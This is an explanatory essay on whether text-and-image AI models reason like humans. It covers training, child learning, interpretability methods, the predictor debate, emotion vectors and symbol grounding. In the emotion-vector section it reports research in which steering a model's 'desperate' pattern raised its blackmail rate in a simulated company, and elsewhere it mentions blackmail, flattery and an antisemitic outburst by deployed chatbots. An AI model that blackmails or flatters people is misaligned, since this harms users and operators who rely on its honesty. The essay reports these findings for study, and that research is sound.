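# Do text-and-image models reason like humans?

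## What are these models trained on, and what would count as reasoning like a human?

A text-and-image model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers train it mainly to take in and produce text and images, and it has no body through which it learns. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini belong broadly to this family. They hold conversations, write software and solve hard problems in mathematics, and their answers often read as if a person had written them. People acquire such abilities differently, growing up in a body that moves, feels and has needs, and picking up language along the way. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience, philosophy and computer science disagree about how far these two ways of learning produce similar results. The disagreement matters in practice because someone who expects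 a model to reason like a person will predict its behaviour and interpret its explanations differently from someone who doesn't.

### From tokens to an assistant

A model receives its input as tokens, which are units such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a patch of an image. Each token enters the network as a long list of numbers. For text, a program splits the string into pieces and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. For an image, a typical method cuts the picture into small squares, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels cut into squares of 16 by 16 gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 tokens. The network then processes words and patches in the same way. Most systems that take in sound or control robots also turn audio and robot actions into tokens before a language model processes them, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes.

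Pre-training is the first and largest phase of training. The model receives the beginning of an existing document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next would have been slightly more probable. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Measured in bits, the loss is 1 when p is one half and about 6.6 when p is one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss over trillions of tokens.

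That formula does not measure truth, usefulness, or the steps the model takes to reach its probabilities. Achieving a low loss can still require considerable ability. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution, which a model can continue well only if it has some way of multiplying. But training rewards any method of reaching 9,716 equally, whether it is the long multiplication taught in school or a procedure that no person has ever used.

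Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant or problem solver. Developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what they want, such as being more helpful and accurate. Part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. The score may reflect people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, the result of an automatic check. Whereas pre-training teaches the model to predict existing text, most of it written by people, reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns a good score, so a model could drift away from human ways of working in this phase even if pre-training had brought it close to them.

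### How a child learns

These models differ from children most obviously in how much language they learn from. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated how many words people encounter by a given age, from children who hear little speech to adults who also read a lot. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that it pre-trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens.

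| Learner | Low estimate | High estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 | 6 million words | 60 million words | Frank |
| Adult of 20 | 30 million words | 400 million words | Frank |
| DeepSeek-V4 | more than 32 trillion tokens | | DeepSeek |

Tokens are often shorter than words, but this barely narrows the gap. Even if every word took two tokens, DeepSeek's training data would contain about 40,000 words for every word a well-read twenty-year-old has encountered. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) raises a better reason for caution, which is that a language model gets only the text, without the rich setting in which people encounter words.

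Training models on only as many words as a child hears helps show how much a child's surroundings contribute to learning. The BabyLM challenge, a competition for models trained on small amounts of text, limited the size of the training set but let entrants run through it as often as they liked. Even the most impressive entries could not handle basic questions, which children manage by age two, according to *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months of age. With more data, these models improved acceptably on grammar, but they gained less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificially generated text. A plausible explanation is that transcripts omit what the child was looking at or holding when someone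 spoke, which is most of what teaches a child about the world.

Children also seem to get better at learning words with age. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a growth model to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In this model, the odds that a child says a given word rise in proportion to t^κ, where t is the child's age and κ (kappa) measures acceleration. If κ were 1, every hour of listening would count the same, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates for κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6 doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may need to hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from one visit to the zoo. Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech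 to children, and their κ was around 1. The comparison has two limitations. Parents report what children say, which depends on how well they can speak as well as which words they know, and the language models used GPT-2, a design from 2019. Still, the difference is very large, and Frank suggests that maturing memory, faster processing and using known words to work out new ones may contribute to it.

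Counting words understates the child's input, though. According to estimates collected by Xie and Alanwar, the eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second, the skin perhaps 1 million and the ear 100,000, whereas speech carries about 39. These figures are accurate to within about a factor of ten. A child who is awake for twelve hours a day takes in about 8 × 10^14 bits through the eyes by the age of five. DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens, at 17 bits each (enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 131,072), come to about 5 × 10^14. By this crude count, the child gets about as much data as the model but a tiny fraction of the words. Much of the visual stream repeats itself from one moment to the next, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but on these figures the claim that "children learn from far less" holds only for language.

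The child also acts, which changes what it takes in next. Children create their own occasions for learning by pointing, crawling and babbling, according to a framework reported by Technology Networks, a science news site. A model in pre-training has no such influence, because the next token in the document stays the same whatever the model predicts. A child also gets hungry, tired and hurt, so some outcomes matter to it well before anyone can explain why, whereas the next-token loss has no counterpart to hunger. Theories of embodiment, which hold that a body's senses, movements and needs shape how one learns and thinks, build on these differences.

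Models usually begin pre-training with random parameters, while evolution has shaped an infant's brain, and some researchers hold that infants have innate knowledge of objects and agents. Frank lists this inheritance, along with the senses and social exchange, among the possible explanations for why children need far fewer words than models to learn language. If inheritance explains most of that gap, adding a camera or a robot arm to a model would narrow it less than the difference in experience suggests.

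### Does "text and images" still describe the leading models?

Some strong models don't handle images. DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes in only text, according to the model's page at NVIDIA (2026). Google's models cover more than text and images. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its open Gemma 4 models, lists web documents, code, images, audio and video for pre-training, and examples of instructions, reinforcement learning data and data on human preferences for post-training. Google also used its Gemini 3 models to generate some of the training material, so the text is no longer purely a record of what people wrote.

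These models take in sound and video somewhat differently from a child. The Gemma 4 models process video as a sequence of still frames, according to Google's model card. Google trained Gemini Omni Flash, which produces video with sound, on audio and video paired with written captions at several levels of detail, according to its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*. Language therefore accompanies much of what such a model learns from audio and video.

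The contrast between learning passively from text and learning actively as a child has weakened more. Many current models can use tools. The model writes a request, such as to run a program or search the web, and gets the result back as further input. Combined with reinforcement learning, this gives a model something like action with consequences, inside a computer. Some models can also take live input. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* announced a speech model with a feature called proactive video, which Business Today's *Google announces Gemini 4 Live* describes as watching a camera feed and speaking up when something changes. This is a way of using a finished model, and Google's announcement does not present it as a way of training one.

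Models built for robotics come closest to having a body. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a model based on Gemini 3.5 Flash with added training data on "embodied reasoning", meaning tasks about space, time and physical objects. The model accepts text, images, video and audio, but it outputs only text, which other software has to turn into movement.

What Anthropic and OpenAI train their models on is harder to establish. Anthropic describes the data for Claude Fable 5 as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets and synthetic data, but this description doesn't give the proportion of text. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades the European summaries from A+ to F, gave those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a D+ for usefulness. Based on the available documents, "text and images" is too narrow a description of what the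 leading models take in. The documents are more consistent with the other half of the definition, since none describes a general-purpose model that learned through its own body, with needs to meet and injuries to avoid.

### Three kinds of resemblance

Whether such a model reasons like a human depends on what has to match. Suppose Ana and Ben each sort the same shuffled hand of cards by suit, and by rank within each suit. Ana picks up one card at a time and puts it in its place among the cards she already holds. Ben spreads all his cards on the table and keeps taking the lowest one left until none remain. Both end up with their cards in the same order.

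Ana and Ben show resemblance in output, which means that two systems give the same answers and make the same errors, although there are no errors to compare here. They lack resemblance in method because they reach the answer by different internal steps. Suppose Carla has memorised a number from 1 to 52 for every card and sorts by number. She may slide cards into place exactly as Ana does and end up with the same sorted hand. But Carla treats the king of clubs (13) and the ace of diamonds (14) as adjacent, while Ana thinks of them as cards from different suits and opposite ends of the ranking. Carla and Ana therefore lack resemblance in representation, which would require them to treat the same things as similar and the same things as different. A representation here is a pattern of internal activity that carries information the system uses, such as what object a picture shows.

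The neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction in his book *Vision* (1982). He argued that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its input and output, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as neurons or silicon chips. Resemblance in output belongs mainly to the computational level. Resemblance in representation and resemblance in method both belong to the algorithmic level, but Carla's case is a reason to keep them apart there. A system could resemble humans in any of these three ways without resembling them at the level of implementation, where brains and chips plainly differ.

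When people say that a model "reasons like a human", they usually mean more than that it gets the same answers, since a pocket calculator gets the same sums as an accountant. Behaviour can also reveal the method behind an answer. Suppose Ana and Ben are each sorting cards from a table. Ana picks up any card and slots it into place in her hand, while Ben always looks for the lowest card left. Halfway through, Ana has a sorted run of whichever cards she happened to pick up first, while Ben has the lowest cards of the whole set in their final order. If the cards are almost sorted to begin with, Ana saves a good deal of work, but Ben still has to search the table for every card. Psychologists have long inferred people's methods from similar evidence, such as response times and typical mistakes, because they cannot look inside a person to see the method, as they can with a model.

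### How researchers look inside

One family of methods compares similarity structures. Researchers choose a set of items, say a hundred common objects, and record the pattern of activity that each one produces inside the network. They then make a table of how similar the patterns are for every pair of items, which has 4,950 entries for a hundred items. They build the same table for another system, from people's similarity ratings, brain recordings or a second model, and measure how well the two tables agree. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) formally defines systems f and g as aligned if the similarity K_f(x_i, x_j) corresponds to K_g(x_i, x_j) across pairs of inputs. A nearest-neighbour variant checks only whether each item has the same closest companions in both systems. These methods are attractive because researchers don't have to match individual neurons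 with individual units in a network. A good match is direct evidence that the two systems have similar representations, at least for the items in the set. But if the set contains only animals and tools, any system that separates the two will score fairly well. A match also doesn't show what the patterns represent. In an example that Landau and Keren borrow from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a pattern that normally occurs for dogs also occurs for a horse in poor light, so it could represent either dogs alone or both dogs and badly lit horses. A similarity table cannot settle which, or show that the system uses the pattern for anything, so it cannot establish whether the system reasons by the same method as people.

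Other methods try to read information directly from the network's activity. A probe is a simple program that researchers train to predict some property from that activity, such as whether a sentence is about the past. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity carries that information in a form that is easy to extract. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one might work out the answer by itself. A probe can detect only the properties its designers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limit by breaking each pattern of activity into a few active "features" from a very long list that it has learned without labels. Researchers then inspect which texts activate a given feature. Either tool can show that a model encodes a distinction people also make, which is a similarity in representation, but researchers have to intervene on the activity to show that the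 model uses that information. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers injected features for sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm into an AI assistant's activity. These features are active on text where humans show those traits, and injecting them made the assistant behave the same way. Such a result shows that the features can cause the behaviour, but not what sequence of steps the model follows between question and answer.

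In ablation, researchers switch off part of a network, for instance by setting its activity to zero or to an average value, and see whether performance suffers. In the card example, this is like taking away the table, so that Ben's procedure breaks down but Ana can still sort. If switching off one component ruins a model's addition but not its spelling, addition depends on that component in a way that spelling does not. This makes ablation one of the better ways to find out a model's method, especially when researchers combine it with probes that show what each component carries. But another part of the network may take over the job and hide the dependence, or the damage may disrupt everything downstream and make an unimportant part look vital. Comparing the model's method with a human's also requires evidence about the human's steps, which has to come from behaviour, brain recordings and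 natural brain injuries such as strokes. Xie and Alanwar recount that people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and algebra. This helps show what human calculation does not depend on, but gives much less evidence about its steps. Resemblance in method is therefore the hardest of the three to establish, even with full access to the model.

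## Does predicting what humans write require thinking as humans do?

People wrote most of the text that models learn to predict in pre-training. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that a model which predicts this text very well need not think as people do. Yudkowsky has warned for many years that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. Much of the dispute over his argument took place among people who share or reject that worry, since a humanlike mind seems easier to anticipate than an alien one. But the argument is about prediction and doesn't depend on any view of the danger.

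### The predictor argument

Yudkowsky distinguishes producing text from predicting it. Suppose someone makes up a string of nonsense words that ends in "mongo". The speaker can't get this wrong, because whatever they say is something a human said. A model predicting the string is scored only on the probability it gave to "mongo" beforehand. To make that probability as high as 20%, it would need to know a great deal about the speaker, perhaps from everything they had ever posted online. Such a model could also imitate the speaker convincingly, but it would do so by solving a prediction problem that the speaker never faced.

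The gap also appears in less whimsical text. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes, which is extremely hard when they are large. Scientists writing a results section already know what their experiment found, while a model has to predict the finding from the preceding text. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict token by token, with a fixed number of processing steps for each token. The model also has to predict the particular mistakes a writer makes, which doesn't require it to be prone to them itself.

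The argument has five steps:

1. Training rewards a model for the probability it gives to the next token, whatever steps it took to get there.
2. The next token depends on facts about the writer and the world that the model has to infer. The writer already has these facts or doesn't need them.
3. The model's problem therefore differs from the writer's, and parts of it are harder.
4. A learning process that works on a different problem, with different hardware and a different way of adjusting itself, will probably find different methods.
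5. It would therefore be surprising if a good predictor of human text thought as humans do.

Most objections to Yudkowsky's post concerned the word "harder". He called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the models' task is harder than being a human. Commenters pointed out that there is no obvious limit to how well one can do at being human either, and that more intelligent people do many parts of it better. We can compare the difficulty of two tasks only after specifying how well each must be done. Predicting text about as well as an ordinary reader might be easier than living an ordinary life, but no one could predict it perfectly. One commenter added that the task only has to be different, not harder, to support the conclusion that models think differently from humans. This seems right, and the argument loses little without the claim about difficulty.

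The argument depends more on step 4, which has less support. Yudkowsky compares predicting human writing to predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, which people can do without having anything in their heads that behaves like a handaxe. But human writers process information and a handaxe doesn't, so a system could model a piece of human reasoning by carrying out the same reasoning. Someone modeling a stone doesn't have that option.

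### Aliens, program logs and a bar full of drunks

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a post from May 2023, states that predicting a process well does not imply having a similar structure to it. In one of its thought experiments, aliens train a large language model (LLM) of the usual design on their own civilisation's internet. If training text determines how a model thinks, this model should think like the aliens and differ from our models about as much as the aliens differ from us. If the network's design and the prediction task matter more, the two models should resemble each other more than either resembles the beings whose text it learned from. The post also leaves open that all capable minds converge, in which case humans, aliens and both models would be alike in some important sense.

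Nobody can run this experiment, and a reader's guess about the result will mostly reflect what they already believed. A commenter on the post suggested a more practical test, in which researchers take a partly predictable process that has nothing to do with people, play it to a person as sound, and feed it to an untrained model as tokens. They would then check whether the person is surprised at the same points where the model predicts badly. If so, the similarity would have to come from how the two learn, because the data would contain no human behaviour to copy.

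Another thought experiment concerns a model trained only on logs, the lines of text that programs print as they run. The model could predict the next line of a log by working out what the program must be and running it internally, or by remembering many kinds of log and extrapolating from the most similar ones. The post's author guesses that the model would do something closer to extrapolation, but allows that its early layers might reconstruct the program and its later layers might run a few steps of it.

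Even a predictor that does model the program can use a different method. A programmer who reads code that adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 can predict that it will print 5,050 by computing 100 × 101 / 2. The computer translates the code into instructions for its processor, then performs the additions one after another. They reach the same output through almost entirely different steps, so accurate prediction doesn't require the same method. But the programmer used a shortcut, and for many programs nobody knows a quicker way to get the output than to run them. If some human thinking is like that, a very accurate predictor would have to do equivalent work, although a merely good one could approximate it.

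The post also imagines a model that learns to predict the next piece of a brain scan instead of the next word, and accepts that such a model might share features with the brain. It therefore allows that data can shape how a model thinks, but objects that ordinary text is only a sparse record of human thoughts.

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training might actively steer a model away from becoming like the people it predicts. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a bar. Doing this would not make her drunk. If it did, her thinking would get sloppy, she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol, and her predictions would get worse. Anyone adjusting her brain to improve the predictions would therefore learn to avoid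 changes that made her drunk.

Drunkenness suits this argument unusually well because it impairs almost everything the actress has to do. Many human traits don't. A model predicting a careful accountant's sums benefits from being able to do sums, and one predicting a detective's deductions benefits from being able to deduce. We should therefore expect training to keep out states that interfere with prediction, but not abilities that help with it. Anger falls somewhere in between, so it is a more informative case than drunkenness.

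Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether a model might predict anger by becoming angry. They say people partly work this way. To predict what Alice will do when she is angry, a person lets part of themselves be angry and notices what they would then do. This works because people share the same basic brain structure, so each can use their own brain as a template for someone else's. A model can't do this, because it starts out nothing like any of the people it has to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares add that efficient reasoning about an uncertain event rarely looks like a detailed simulation of it, since the reasoner usually has to consider several possibilities at once.

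The point about templates is correct for the start of training, when the parameters are random, but it's less clear that it holds at the end. A model uses the same parameters for every writer, and writers have a lot in common, so an efficient solution might be to learn general machinery for "a person in this situation" and adjust it for Alice or Carol. That machinery would also be a template, though a learned one. It would still differ from a person's template, which that person also uses to think and act in their own life.

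### From "need not" to "does not"

The programmer's shortcut shows that a system can predict human text well without using human methods, but not that models' methods actually differ from ours. Showing that would require evidence of what training tends to find, which a thought experiment can't provide. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* acknowledges that its examples are not meant to show definitively that future models won't think like humans. It also considers only the prediction of one token or a few, leaving out written reasoning and dialogue. Current models depend heavily on both, and on reinforcement learning. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's post remarked that, by 2024, the question of what a model trained only on human text could do had become academic.

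Being trained by prediction doesn't make a mind alien if the brain learns in a similar way. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. On this view, a child learns to add partly because addition helps her predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". But when she does sums she isn't thinking about prediction, just as she isn't thinking about reproduction, which evolution selected her ancestors for. Alexander concludes that we can learn little about what a mind's thoughts are like from the process that shaped it. His example is Claude, which tracks where a line of text should break by rotating curves in a six-dimensional space. This looks nothing like "guessing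 the next word", and Alexander suspects that the brain's low-level procedures are just as strange. If he is right, the training objective alone gives us no good reason to expect models to think like humans or to think differently.

### Reasons to expect resemblance anyway

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, argues that human text pushes models towards human thinking much more strongly than the predictor argument implies. His argument rests on distillation, in which engineers train one neural network on the inputs and outputs of another until it behaves like the original, without needing access to the original's parameters. The brain is also a neural network, and text records a large sample of human brains' outputs and some of their inputs. Training a model on the internet would therefore partially distil human minds. On this view, human-like thinking would be the default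 outcome however many other kinds of mind are possible, because training doesn't pick a mind at random.

This is a serious reply to the idea that a model could end up reasoning in any way at all. But engineers who distil a network can usually feed it any input they like, and they often record the probability it gives to every possible answer. Text supplies only the words someone wrote, and leaves out most of what they saw, remembered and felt. Even successful distillation doesn't guarantee that the two networks go through the same steps, since the new one commonly has fewer layers. Cannell cites the models' human-like biases as confirmation, but different procedures can produce similar mistakes.

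Cannell estimates that people think at about ten tokens per second, or some 10 billion tokens over thirty years. Someone who wrote a thousand words a day for that long would produce 11 million words, roughly a thousandth as many. In comments under the username jacob_cannell, he argues that learning systems can infer human thought from language even though so little of it is written down, because they can recover hidden structure from partial evidence, as they do when they infer the three-dimensional world from flat images. People also learn from one another through language, he says, without direct access to anyone's thoughts. Another commenter objected that someone who can infer physics from images is very different from physics.

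Both of them have a point, and which one matters more depends on the kind of thought. A person can model a storm without getting wet, but a system that models an accountant's addition in enough detail has done the addition. The difference between representing thinking and doing it is small when the thinking consists of working something out, and much larger when it involves a racing heart or an empty stomach.

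*Nature < Nurture for AIs*, by Scott Viteri, gives a different reason to expect resemblance. Viteri argues that a sufficiently capable AI's training data and procedure matter more than its being made of transistors and transformers (transformers are the network design behind most current language models). He thinks only a small fraction of possible minds work well, so pressure to be competent drives different systems towards similar solutions. For example, he says the most competent AIs use nearly the same architecture, and sufficiently accurate image classifiers tend to form the same features, such as curve detectors. He also predicts that two different kinds of network would behave much alike if trained to the same loss. He adds that the best way to guess what a chatbot will say about ancient Rome is to read about ancient Rome rather than study the chatbot's parameters.

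The last two points concern output, and a predictor that worked nothing like a human would also talk about Rome the way its sources do. The claim that few solutions work well bears more directly on method, but it's easy to overstate. Several quite different ways of sorting a long list all come close to the best possible speed, so requiring efficiency can rule out some methods and still leave more than one. What counts as efficient also depends on the hardware. A brain has to save energy and a model can absorb trillions of tokens, so a solution that needs an enormous memory may be practical for a model but not for a brain. Viteri himself concedes that models with only pre-training are "pretty alien", though he expects that some reinforcement learning could turn them into convincing humans.

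In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend the importance of training data. Evolution can influence behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every parameter of a network directly, which makes it more like the way experience changes the connections in a brain. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, and they expect a model's behaviour to follow its data similarly closely. They also observe that the incidents Yudkowsky and Soares present as signs of alien drives, which include blackmail, flattery and an antisemitic outburst by the chatbot Grok, are all distinctly human.

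Both sides should expect a system trained on human text to behave in human-looking ways, including badly, so the incidents are weak evidence for either theory over the other. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a model trained only on kind words would still be giving a performance. If so, no amount of kindness in conversation could count against their view, which Barnett and colleagues criticize as unfalsifiable. Evidence from inside the models is more likely to fit one theory better than the other.

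### The next line of an angry letter

Suppose a tenant writes to her landlord that the boiler has been broken for three weeks, that he has twice promised to send a plumber, and that her daughter now sleeps in a coat. What will she write next?

The tenant is angry and writes it. A model has to work out that two broken promises make a third one worthless, that complaints of this kind tend to end in a demand with a deadline, and that anger makes some phrases more likely and others less. It also has to allow for being wrong about her mood. If m stands for her possible moods, the best probability for the next words is

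P(next words) = Σ P(m) × P(next words given m),

where the sum runs over all the moods. Say the letter so far makes open anger 60% likely, cold formality 30% and pleading 10%. Say too that an openly angry writer starts the next line with "Please" 2% of the time, a coldly formal one 10% and a pleading one 60%. The model should then give "Please" a probability of 0.012 + 0.03 + 0.06, or about 10%. If "Please" does come next, the loss is 3.3 bits. A model that had thrown itself wholly into anger would have said 2% and lost 5.6 bits. The committed model would do a little better on many of the letters where the tenant really is furious, but over a large number of letters with these proportions, the mixture has the lowest average loss.

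This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a good predictor keeps several possibilities open without adopting one of them as its own mood. But each term in the sum also involves something Cannell's argument emphasises. To estimate what an angry tenant would write, the model must have learned how anger turns a grievance into words, and it can learn this only from people who were angry or could imagine being angry.

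Writing the letter differs from predicting it because a program repeatedly picks one token according to the model's probabilities and feeds it back in as input. If it picks "Please", the chance that the writer is pleading rises from 10% to 59%, and later words will tend to make the mood clearer. People who call language models "simulators", a term discussed in a reply to Yudkowsky's post, are referring to this repeated sampling. The finished letter can therefore express one consistent mood even though the model initially gave several moods some probability.

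Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such moods inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a pattern, or vector, for each one. The "angry" vector became active when a user complained that a colleague had taken credit for their work, even though the message never named the emotion. In another test, the researchers changed only the number of milligrams of a painkiller that a user reported taking, and the emotion vectors responded to how dangerous the dose was. The model evidently represents emotions in terms of what a situation means, not just which words appear.

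It is harder to say whether such a representation is a state of the predictor. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, the vectors track whichever emotion matters for the current token, and do not by themselves track how any one character feels. The model can recover a character's mood from earlier tokens. If a breezy reply from the landlord followed the tenant's letter, the anger pattern would probably fade as the reply began, even though the tenant would still be angry while reading it. In this respect the model is much more like the actress than the drunks.

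But the vectors also affect what the model does when it speaks as an assistant. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities and scored its preferences on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's score by 303 points on average, and adding "blissful" raised it by 212. In a simulated company, strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. So these patterns are more than stored knowledge about other people's feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right, though, because the assistant may itself be a character whose words the model is predicting, and an emotion could change what the character says without affecting the model's own skill at prediction.

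Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the vectors represent the concepts of emotions and are not emotions in any functional sense. They say an emotion has to interpret a situation and then reorganise the whole system in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions about the threat and affects what a person remembers, and these changes last as long as the fear does. They see some interpretation in Claude but no reorganisation, because the model performs the same fixed sequence of computations for every token. They also note that brain imaging has failed to find a consistent signature for each human emotion, which makes Claude's consistent vectors look more like concepts than feelings.

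The comparison with brain imaging is weaker than it seems, because averaging over 1,200 stories would produce a single tidy vector even if the underlying activity varied a lot between stories. The objection about reorganisation is stronger, at least for speed, but less certain for attention. A transformer weighs earlier tokens differently depending on their content, so an anger pattern could in principle narrow what the model draws on, and Goldenberg and Gross cite no measurement that rules this out. They say they would accept sustained changes in attention, speed and responses as evidence of emotion, whatever the system is made of. Researchers could test part of this on the tenant's letter by strengthening the anger pattern and checking whether the model gets worse at something unrelated to her mood, such as reporting the letter's date.

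## What does a body add to thought, and can text supply it?

The tenant who wrote to her landlord knows what a cold flat feels like. A model that continues her letter has never felt cold, and learned the word from sentences about weather, soup and unfriendly people. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether such experience affects what a word means or how anyone thinks with it, and did so long before language models existed.

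### Symbols, senses and metaphors

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words. A person who already spoke another language might manage it, as codebreakers sometimes do, because they know a lot about the world and what people say about it. Harnad thought that a person with no first language would be stuck, even with the whole of Chinese literature to read. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and what it stands for in the world. Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have this connection without depending on people to interpret them.

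Harnad's own solution starts with the senses. People form internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and use them to judge how alike two horses look. They also learn which features distinguish horses from everything else, and use those to name one. Once they have learned "horse" and "stripes" this way, the description "horse with stripes" is enough for them to recognise the first zebra they see. So in Harnad's theory, people can learn most words from language alone, provided they have learned some through the senses. He also wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for theories of the mind, so someone who only wants a machine to perform well has no reason to insist that its symbols mean anything to it.

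The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou gave the senses a larger role. His 1999 theory of perceptual symbols opposes theories based on what he called "amodal" symbols, which keep no trace of the sense they came from. Those theories have to explain how the mind translates perception into arbitrary symbols, which *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) calls the transduction problem. Barsalou argued that the mind doesn't need to make this translation, because when someone thinks about a hammer, the brain partly reruns the activity involved in seeing one, gripping it and hearing it strike.

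The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson extended the idea to abstract thought in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). English speakers say that prices rise, that they grasp an argument and that a relationship has reached a dead end. Lakoff and Johnson claimed that people also think in these terms. In their view, for example, people understand quantity through height because they have often seen the level in a container rise as they poured in more liquid.

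These theories could support either of two claims. The strong thesis is that a system without a body cannot have human-like concepts. The weak thesis is that a body shapes concepts, so a system without one would have different versions of some of them. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that words such as "grasp" and "run" engage brain circuits associated with those movements, which fits both claims. To support the strong thesis, researchers would have to show that people can't understand the words without that activity. Lakoff and Johnson's metaphors fit the weak thesis better, because they are common in writing. A model can learn from text that prices rise and that high prices are large ones, even though it has never raised the level of water in a glass by pouring in more.

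### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied Harnad's problem to language models. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate by it. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns an actual window. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn which expression goes with which intent, however much text it gets.

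They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" to real sticks and bears. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

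Later models did much better. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observe that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, so in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the octopus. The original story was therefore wrong about what text-trained systems would be able to do. Its conclusion about meaning could still be true, since one can always say that A supplies the meaning when she reads the reply. Bender and Koller had already argued similarly about translation. If a system trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as any other, they wrote, accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding. Their position is consistent, but it means that knowing whether a system understands meaning in their sense helps us much less to predict what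 it will be able to do.

Bender and Koller also limit their argument to models trained on pure form, and they accept that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs. They allow that programming code provides partial grounding if it includes tests that specify a program's expected output for a particular input, and if developers have equipped the model to use those tests. Most current models learn from captioned images, ratings or the results of running programs, so the strict version of the argument doesn't apply to them.

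### Meaning from relations, and reference without a body

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that text gives a model more than Bender and Koller allow. In Xie and Alanwar's summary of their view, an internal state gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other states, so training on text can give a model important parts of what words mean. This is plausible for a word like "uncle", since nobody learns what an uncle is from the way uncles look. If a system can work out that Omar is Leila's uncle from the fact that he is her mother's brother, and can draw similar conclusions in other cases, it has most of what people have when they understand the word.

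Relations between concepts are less able to explain what "coconut" means. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent, and something has to determine which of them is about our world. They allow that relations may be enough for words such as "and" and "therefore", which don't refer to objects.

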